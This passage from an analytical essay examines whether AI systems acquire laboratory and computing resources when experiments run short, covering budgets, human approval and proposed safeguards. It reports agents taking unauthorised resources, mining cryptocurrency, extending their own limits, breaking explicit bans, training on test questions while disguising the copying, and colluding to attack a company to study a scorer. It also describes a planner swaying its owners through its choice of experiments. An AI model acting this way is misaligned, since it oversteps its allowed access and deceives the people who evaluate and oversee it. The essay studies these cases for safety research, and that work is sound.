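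Hiring has other drawbacks. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some of GPT-5's plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. A hired laboratory can also refuse an order. This is an advantage for safety, because someone outside the project can look at what the AI plans to do.

Hiring can still be resource acquisition, even though the system never owns a robot, if it pays with money it earned on the side.

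### Budgets and approvals

A fixed budget is the simplest limit. The company might give its system 25,000 tests that expire after a year and can't be sold or exchanged. The system shouldn't be able to add to the account, because then the budget would only be starting capital. A budget that is too small would give a threshold solver a reason to exceed it, and AI agents have sometimes exceeded their budgets, so the account itself should reject orders once the budget runs out.

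The company could also have someone approve each order. In the Ginkgo experiment, approving each plate would have taken little time. At ten minutes for each of the 480 plates, a scientist would have needed 80 hours over six months. Approving each mixture, at two minutes apiece, would have taken her about 980 hours, or half a working year.

Slow experiments also make approval less of a burden. A two-hour wait for approval adds 10 percent to the time for a plate that takes 20 hours, but it makes a one-minute simulation take 121 times as long. So while slow experiments give a solver a reason to acquire laboratories, they also give people time to check what it's doing.

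This advantage shrinks as laboratories get bigger. Google DeepMind plans for its automated laboratory in Britain to make and examine hundreds of materials a day. If each approval took ten minutes, approving 300 materials a day would take 50 hours of work daily. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

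Approvers could save time by leaving routine checks to software. Ginkgo's checking program worked well, and only two of the 480 plates had serious flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for more of other reagents, and the wells exceeded their 20-microlitre limit. The program hadn't been written to catch this tiny overrun of an allotment, and staff then added a rule against it. In the other, a unit-conversion mistake left wells with nothing but two sugars.

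Software is less useful for judging whether an experiment is worth doing. In the first three rounds, staff had another language model play the part of a senior scientist and grade GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, so Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that the grades helped.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) suggests dividing the work in biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, and AI would keep reviewing the hypotheses as results came in. A record would link each result to the hypothesis behind it. A scientist could then approve a line of work instead of hundreds of separate orders, and later check whether the results had justified it.

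### Keeping the planner away from the controls

GPT-5 planned the experiments, but Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that moved the robots, so that GPT-5 could concentrate on biology instead of debugging. A similar separation could serve as a safety measure, with one system proposing experiments and another system, or a person, deciding whether to carry them out.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, take this idea much further. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part of the system would generate theories that might account for the data and give each a probability. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

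P(answer | data) = sum over theories *T* of P(answer | *T*) × P(*T* | data)

If two theories remain plausible and disagree about a drug, the system should report that it's uncertain instead of picking the answer people would like. It would also treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone wrote it, without assuming it's true.

Researchers could use such a system to choose experiments. With *H* for the system's uncertainty about the theories, the expected value of an experiment in bits is

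*H* before the experiment − average *H* after it

For two compounds with equal chances and a test that is right 90 percent of the time, this comes to the 0.53 bits calculated earlier. By this measure, more data would nearly always be useful, as it is for the maximizer. But the Scientist AI would only identify the most informative experiment, and people would decide whether the information was worth the resources.

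Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability were high enough. In a laboratory, it could check every order before it reached the robots. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the approach.

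In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get everything they want from superintelligent AI through a collection of services, without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. A service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources, delivers the result and stops. For the tumour cells, one service could rank the million compounds, another could design the mixtures and a third could interpret the results. The ranking service does its job equally well whether or not anyone finds a drug, so it has no reason to acquire another robot.

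Someone or something still has to coordinate the services. At Ginkgo, people decided when to start a new round, what to buy and when to stop. If the company gave those decisions to a program with the goal of finding a compound, the argument from experiments would apply to that program, which could commission as many services as it could pay for. The Scientist AI has the same weakness, because anyone could write a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers. Both proposals therefore depend on people continuing to make the decisions between steps.

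### Choosing experiments as a form of influence

A planner that controls no resources can still affect what its owners do. Suppose a company will double the laboratory's budget after any encouraging result, and the planner can propose either of two error-free tests. The first has a 50 percent chance of an encouraging result and yields one bit of information. The second has a 95 percent chance but yields only 0.29 bits. If the planner is trying to get a bigger laboratory, it should propose the second. It doesn't need to lie about the result, and the company still makes the final decision, but it does so using evidence the planner chose.

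The company can make this harder by having the planner state the odds of success before each test. If the planner admits the odds are 95 percent, a success is no reason to double the budget. If it says 50 percent and then succeeds in at least 19 of 20 tests, the company should be suspicious, because at those odds this would happen by luck only about once in 50,000 sets of 20 tests. This check works for frequent, similar tests but not for a single trial that takes three years.

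Taking the choice of experiments away from the AI would prevent this kind of influence, but Claude's results in *DiscoverPhysics* suggest it would also lose much of the benefit. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues more generally that systems that act for themselves will beat systems that only advise people, partly because they don't have to wait for a person and partly because they can choose the data they learn from.

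Anyone in a race will be tempted to stop waiting for human approval. Autonomous laboratories can work through the night, when nobody is there to approve anything, although people still have to repair them. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes both the automation and the repairs. A laboratory that pauses for approval from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. loses 15 hours a day. Its managers could have someone approve a night's work in advance, with little downside if the experiments don't depend on each other. If each experiment depends on the last, they have to choose between leaving the laboratory idle and letting it run unsupervised.

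The separation between planning and acting is also weakening. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, presents a system that works out which abilities a laboratory lacks for an experiment, then develops them by building digital models of the equipment, practising in simulation and teaching the robots new skills. To make quantum dots (tiny crystals that glow), it developed a procedure with 19 robotic stages. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans, and the system used equipment the laboratory already had. This is a promising way for a solver to work within the resources it is given, but it also gives the AI much of the work that Ginkgo's staff had kept for themselves.

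Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 it opened a biology laboratory in the San Francisco area where Claude controls the robots (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). It has also developed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment, write the scripts that coordinate several instruments, and find and fix errors. Ginkgo kept GPT-5 away from such scripts because debugging would have distracted the model. That reason no longer applies once a model debugs well, and then only a deliberate safety rule would keep it away from the scripts.

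### Owners want laboratories too

A company that wants a discovery needs experiments as much as its AI system does, and it can buy a laboratory openly. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and left OpenAI in 2025, says in an interview summarised in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) that without a way to test its ideas, even a superintelligent system can only keep thinking.

Fedus also thinks the published record is a poor substitute for a laboratory. Papers leave out important details of how researchers made a material, two groups may get different results from the same experiment, and hardly anyone publishes failures. He and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, therefore founded Periodic Labs and built a laboratory in Menlo Park, California. In September 2026 the company released a model trained partly on its own laboratory data. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-6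 Astra at interpreting X-ray patterns on the company's own test.

Soon after the small laboratory began work, its scientists and engineers said they couldn't make sense of all the data and needed help. They were short of analysis rather than equipment. We would expect this if the two are complementary inputs, and AI that provides the analysis should then make a bigger laboratory more attractive.

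Investors have put a lot of money into this idea. Periodic Labs started with $300 million (SiliconANGLE, *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI*, 2025). In spring 2026 it was in talks to raise at least $500 million more at a valuation of $7.5 billion (gentic.news, *Periodic Labs hits $7.5B valuation*).

Lila Sciences had raised a total of $550 million by October 2025, according to its *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025). Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) reports that the company leased 235,500 square feet in Cambridge, Massachusetts. By mid-2026, Lila was building a 200,000-square-foot automated laboratory in the city, according to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*.

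Warp Sciences, founded by OpenAI's former head of science, raised $215 million to automate drug chemistry that American companies now send to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Together, the three companies have raised more than $1 billion, some of which must pay for chips and AI researchers rather than laboratories.

Two of the largest AI companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have not published what their laboratories cost. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its first automated laboratory would open in Britain in 2026 and work on new materials. A team of researchers will oversee the work, according to the announcement as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robot Lab* (2025).

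The US government started the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in November 2025. The order that created it required the Department of Energy to review which national laboratories could run experiments directed by AI. In December the department announced more than $320 million of investment in AI for science, some of it for robotics and automation. Much of the programme has little to do with robotic laboratories. For example, the two awards that Fermilab (2026) announced in October are for custom microelectronics and quantum information science.

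These investments weaken step 3 of the argument, because an AI system with a large laboratory is less likely to find its allotment too small. Its owners have acquired the resources for it. The pressure to acquire remains, but it now acts on companies, which have more money than any AI system and can legally buy almost anything a laboratory needs. They may also approve orders less carefully after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that lose money when idle.

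Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce its owners' interest in laboratories. In a test before its release in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 designed 12 molecules meant to attach firmly to a protein, and six of them worked. Deutscher gives the usual success rate as 10 to 15 percent, so a typical project would need 40 to 60 designs to get six that work. Anthropic's new laboratory became public the same month. The company said the laboratory wasn't specifically for drug discovery, so the test may have had nothing to do with the decision. But a model that needs a quarter as many experiments per protein also makes it practical to work on four proteins instead of one.

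### Data from wide deployment

Some of the data an AI system needs might come from outside laboratories. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies will have to deploy their systems throughout the economy to make them superintelligent at most things.

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. They can practise programming because the internet contains huge amounts of code with tests that show whether it works. For most other tasks, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. A system that has read every book on negotiation has seen very few complete records of what negotiators tried and how it turned out, and learning more from each example can't make up for examples that don't exist.

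Reed argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem because AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether their simulated negotiations resembled real ones. He cites a popular programming test where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automated graders accepted. He also argues that some of the information doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want when someone offers it, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't work it out in advance. Reed concludes that automated AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields, and that progress will depend on slow and expensive work with real customers.

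He admits that he makes some of these claims flippantly, and the argument is more convincing for markets than for natural science. One laboratory can measure a crystal's melting point without customers, because the melting point doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Medicine is somewhere in between. A company can screen compounds on cells in private, but it can't learn how a drug affects hundreds of thousands of patients until doctors prescribe it.

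If Reed is right, AI companies will mostly have to obtain data from other people. A hospital that uses an AI system produces data in its ordinary work, and the system learns from the data if the hospital agrees to share them. This counts as receiving, or as trading if the hospital gets a discount in return. It would count as taking if the company or its system kept the records without permission. Reed thinks that organisations with good data have more bargaining power than they realise and should use it.

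He also expects that AI companies may enter other industries when they can't get the data any other way. An AI company that wanted records of drug development could become a drug company, with its own laboratories and trials. So far Anthropic says it isn't competing with drug companies, and it plans to leave some of its laboratory work to outside partners.

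## What have AI research agents done when resources were limited?

The effects of limited resources on problem solvers are easiest to study in AI agents that do AI research, because their experiments run on computers and researchers can measure each agent's spending to the cent. These agents have often stopped with much of their budget unspent. They have also broken rules to get resources, but a shortage of experiments explains only some of those cases.

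### Budgets that agents didn't use up

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, gave six AI agents the job of improving a smaller language model. An agent could change the model's training data, its training settings and the program through which the model used tools. It had $500 per run to pay for training, for running the model and for help from stronger models, and it could check its balance at any time. Each agent did five runs, one for each of five tests, so it had $2,500 in total. Meng and colleagues measured progress by

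share of the gap closed = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

For example, Claude Opus 5 raised the smaller model's score on a programming test from 17.7 to 50.3 percent, which closed about 40 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

| Agent | Spent, out of $2,500 | Share of allotment | Average gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83.3% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76.4% | 48% |
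| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 53.7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 43.8% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34.5% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6.5% | 21% |

The two agents that spent the least also did worst, though they could have paid for many more experiments. GPT-6 Sol submitted two of its five systems without finishing a test of either. No time limit forced it to stop, and unspent money did not count toward its score.

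Meng and colleagues then repeated four of the runs with $1,000 each, and none used all the money. Three scored higher than before, two of them only slightly. In the fourth, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored 6 percentage points lower. With one run per setting, these differences could easily be due to chance. But Opus 5 spent 88 percent of the smaller budget and 87 percent of the larger one, so it may have scaled its work to its budget.

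More training often didn't help either. When Meng and colleagues compared pairs of candidates from the same run, the more heavily trained one did worse in eight of ten pairs.

In March, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had found similar behaviour in older agents. Each agent had a small language model, one powerful AI chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped within two or three hours. This probably hurt their results, because longer runs tended to score higher among agents that used the same software. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped those runs because the agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

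Agents with more open-ended projects have stopped early too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long runs in which the agents spent less than half their budget for paid AI services. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The other tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours. None worked, and it didn't look for another, though it had 110 hours left. The researchers suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work much more slowly.

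Agents also waste much of what they do use. In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight models from leading AI companies spent 52 percent of their chip time on work needed for the answer and 22 percent on unneeded work, and left the chip idle for the rest. Without the waste, they could have done nearly twice as much useful work on the same chip. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that agents repeatedly rediscovered known bugs, got stuck on unproductive approaches, and stopped after finding a few working solutions instead of using the remaining budget to improve them.

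Some of these agents make good use of extra time, though none of them behaves like the maximizer in the two-compound example, which keeps testing as long as tests are free. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro steadily improved its results as researchers gave it more time. Its score after a given number of hours also depended on how long it expected to have, which suggests that the deadline affected how widely it explored.

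### Taking resources before running short

During one run, Opus 5 discovered that it could use AI models without spending its $500 by charging them to a separate account, through which Meng and colleagues paid for the agent's own thinking. It made 15 successful requests this way, worth about 6 cents at list prices. A second AI system watching the run reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run and left it out of their results.

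This counts as taking, even though six cents is only about 0.01 percent of $500. The agent compared its balance before and after the requests, so it seems to have been checking whether they were free. But a shortage of money doesn't explain this well, because the agent had only recently started and still had nearly all its budget.

The agent may have been short of something else. In this experiment it was allowed to get help from only one model, another copy of Opus 5, and it used the separate account to try about 14 models. It may have wanted a better or more varied teacher for the model it was training, or it may have been exploring what it could use. The researchers stopped the run before the agent submitted a system, so we don't know whether it would have used the other models for its research.

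Meng and colleagues report only one such case in 42 runs. If all the runs were equally likely to go wrong, one case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.06 and 13 percent. The runs also used different agents and tasks, so even this wide range is a poor guide to any particular agent's rate.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent called ROME diverted some computing power to mining cryptocurrency while it was being trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI system for completing tasks. On another occasion, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The researchers investigated after a firewall at Alibaba Cloud reported suspicious traffic from their servers. They first suspected a misconfigured server or an outside attacker, but the times of the alerts matched training episodes in which the agent was running code.

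The researchers call this an "instrumental side effect" of training, but they don't show that the mining was a means to anything, as instrumental convergence would require. The agent wasn't asked to mine and didn't need to mine to complete its tasks. The researchers don't say that it received any money or tried to spend any on computing power for its task. Mining also took computing power away from the agent's own training, so it would have been an odd way to try to get more experiments done.

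The availability of computing power explains more of this case than a need for it, since the agent already had powerful chips and could run any code on them. Cryptocurrency mining software is common in public code, so the agent may have copied mining commands from its training data. The traffic occurred at the same times as the agent's actions, which is good evidence that the actions caused it but doesn't show why the agent took them.

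### When the experiments did run short

The best-known case of an agent running out of time comes from Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* (2024), which presents a system that generated research ideas, wrote and ran the code to test them, and turned the results into papers for about $15 each. In one run, its experiments hit the time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour co-written by two of the system's developers, reports that it changed the limit from two hours to four.

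The system clearly made this edit to get the extra time it needed to finish its experiments. It is less clear whether the edit broke a rule. The instructions that Sakana AI later released don't mention the time limit or forbid changing it. The limit also seems to have been in the experiment's own code, which the system was supposed to edit. A student asked to improve a program might also change a two-hour limit she found in it. In the released version, the limit is in a separate program that the system can't edit.

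In another run, the system made its code relaunch itself endlessly. This was more likely a result of confusion than an attempt to get more resources, which is how some have presented it. According to the instructions, a certain command would run after each change, and the system may have misread this as a requirement to add the command itself.

An agent in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) exceeded a stated limit on experiments. The researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to improve algorithms from published papers in up to 20 runs. In one case the agent wrote a plan for a final attempt, then kept experimenting past the limit, apparently because it gave more weight to performance than to the number of runs. It may not have needed the extra runs to succeed, since it reported beating the published method in all eleven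 of the study's projects. A maximizer would behave this way, but "up to 20" in a long set of instructions is a weak limit if exceeding it has no consequences.

Rank and colleagues describe a case with a much clearer rule. They asked GPT-5.1 Codex Max to train a small model to write better stories. The agent had access to a paid OpenAI service that scored the stories, and the instructions forbade using it for anything else. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to make training data with the service and looked for public data instead. It trained the model several times, but the model kept producing garbled text. After about seven hours, with three left, the agent considered using the paid service to make 200 to 500 training examples, and went ahead.

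The agent didn't mention the ban the second time. Rank and colleagues think it broke the ban because the ban had probably dropped out of its context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

Hours of failed training explain why the agent wanted better data, but it had also wanted such data earlier and had obeyed the ban while it could still see the rule. The shortage may have given it a reason to get the data, and it may have gone ahead because it had forgotten the ban. Researchers could test this by repeating the run many times and reminding half of the agents of the ban at the seventh hour. If the reminded agents obeyed, the company in the tumour example could prevent most such violations by repeating its rules, or by having the paid service reject unauthorised requests.

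An agent based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave a more explicit reason for breaking a rule. After all its attempts to train the small model failed, it submitted a ready-made model, which the rules forbade. It wrote in its code that it did this because every attempt had produced garbage. Like the threshold solver with too few tests, it had little to lose. But it used the ready-made model in place of successful experiments and did not try to get more chip time for new ones.

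One of the RSIGym agents was short of training data but kept to its budget. Meng and colleagues cut it off from the internet, so it couldn't download any. Early in the run it tried to record the questions that the test was sending to its model, but the security controls blocked it. The agent then wrote its own practice tasks, trained nine versions of the model and spent $469 of its $500. The version it submitted solved 7.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 10.5 percent for the original model. This is a small example of a solver staying within its allotment after failing to get what it needed, though it may have had no other way to get the data.

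### Raising the score without more experiments

Some rule-breaking has much more to do with how researchers measure success. Rank and colleagues used an AI system to check their agents' work for cheating. It flagged Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs for training the small model on test questions, or on material too close to them. In one case the agent changed the names in the copied programs, which made the copying harder to spot. Opus 4.6 also had the best overall score of any agent, so Rank and colleagues reject the idea that only weak agents cheat, out of desperation.

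A model that has seen the test questions can score well without learning much else. An agent can therefore copy them into its training data instead of running experiments, which gives it less reason to acquire chips. The agent gets a better score with the same resources, although a researcher who wants a better model gets a worse result. Some of the copying may have been accidental. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used a collection of test questions labeled "train" as training data.

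The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was a much larger case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack that gave agents access to Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked.

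Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI hadn't intended. More time or computing power wouldn't have helped them. They could pass only by fooling the scorer, and they worked together on ways to do it. METR found that some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

The agents needed observations because they couldn't work out by reasoning alone how the scorer would grade them. In that respect the case fits the argument from experiments quite well, since a gap in their knowledge led them to use other people's computers. But they wanted the knowledge to get a passing score. If OpenAI had given full credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, and the agents had known this, many of them would have had much less reason to study the scorer.

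### Shortage and opportunity in controlled tests

It's hard to tell from a single incident whether an agent acted out of need or because it had the opportunity. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tried to separate the two. In her experiment, two AI agents shared a limited pool of machines, and each had to finish preparing a piece of software before a deadline. Each agent was responsible only for its own jobs, but the system let it cancel or restart the other's.

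Kanchi varied whether an agent saw interfering with the other's jobs in a list of possible actions, whether the list stated the consequences, and whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other. In the competitive version,

reward = 50 + (own score − other agent's score) / 2

so an agent could gain 50 points by reducing the other's score from 100 to 0. She ran each combination 52 times with each of three models. When the list included interference, the agents interfered in this many runs:

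| Reward | Consequences stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score only | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent interfered in any of the 624 runs where the list left out interference, although the system would still have allowed it. The machines were equally scarce in every version, and one agent always started behind. So scarcity alone didn't lead these agents to interfere, but they often did when the list showed the option and they had a reason to use it. A more resourceful agent might find the option without a list, as Opus 5 found the separate account.

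Kanchi also tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, under the conditions that had most often led older ones to interfere. They never interfered in 100 runs. This is encouraging, but they mostly said they held back because interfering would harm the other agent, not because its jobs weren't theirs to touch. An agent that reasons this way might still use another group's robot on a night when nobody else needs it.

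*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave language models simulated tasks with two tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warned against the harmful tool, but the safe one always returned an error. Models were more likely to choose the harmful tool when they were short of resources. The other five kinds of pressure tested, including a tight deadline and a threat to the model's own survival, also made this more likely. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79 percent of cases, the highest rate of any model tested.

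These results support the idea that a shortage can make a model more likely to break rules. But the effect wasn't specific to resources, since the other pressures also produced it, and the models couldn't complete the task with the safe tool. The results also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless names but kept the same warnings, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 16 to 59 percent. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better, as they did in Kanchi's experiment.

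### From data centres to physical laboratories

Agents without a laboratory don't always look for one. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, told groups of agents to make useful progress in several scientific fields and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced results and draft papers in five areas of theory, some with computer-checked proofs. In a sixth area they proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has yet run. This pattern fits the idea that the need for experiments is a bottleneck, but the agents responded to it by writing proposals. GPT-5 likewise asked for reagents when it worked with Ginkgo's laboratory. These agents may have had no easy way to do anything else, so we can't tell how they would have used an unguarded laboratory robot.

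Dharna and colleagues describe a case with real equipment. Researchers trained an AI controller to keep plasma stable inside an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting the currents in its magnetic coils. The controller succeeded, but it used some coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it.

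The team had connected the controller to the coils, so it hadn't acquired anything. It used the coils because they were available and it had no information about the strain. An agent that misuses a chip in a data centre mostly wastes time and money, and someone can restart the job, but a similar mistake in a laboratory could break a machine that takes months to replace.

Laboratory projects also last much longer. GPT-5.1 Codex Max seems to have lost track of a ban within about five hours, while the work at Ginkgo took six months and a drug trial can take years. Newer agents can handle longer tasks, which also gives them more time to forget a rule. But slow experiments give people many chances to repeat the rules, for instance at the start of each round.

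Early stopping might not carry over to the laboratory either. An agent that gives up after two hours on a chip might also give up after one disappointing plate of cells, but people often start each new round of laboratory work, so they could keep the agent going. Researchers already had to do this when they tested GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench, telling it to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

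A direct test would give the same agent the same laboratory task with either enough robot time or too little, and leave another group's idle robot within reach in both cases. If the agent used the other robot equally often in each case, opportunity would explain its behaviour better than need. If the true rates were 1 percent with enough robot time and 10 percent with too little, researchers would need about 100 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably, by the rule of thumb for clinical trials. They could finish these runs in a few weeks with short tasks on computers, but a single laboratory running projects as long as Ginkgo's one after another would need a century.
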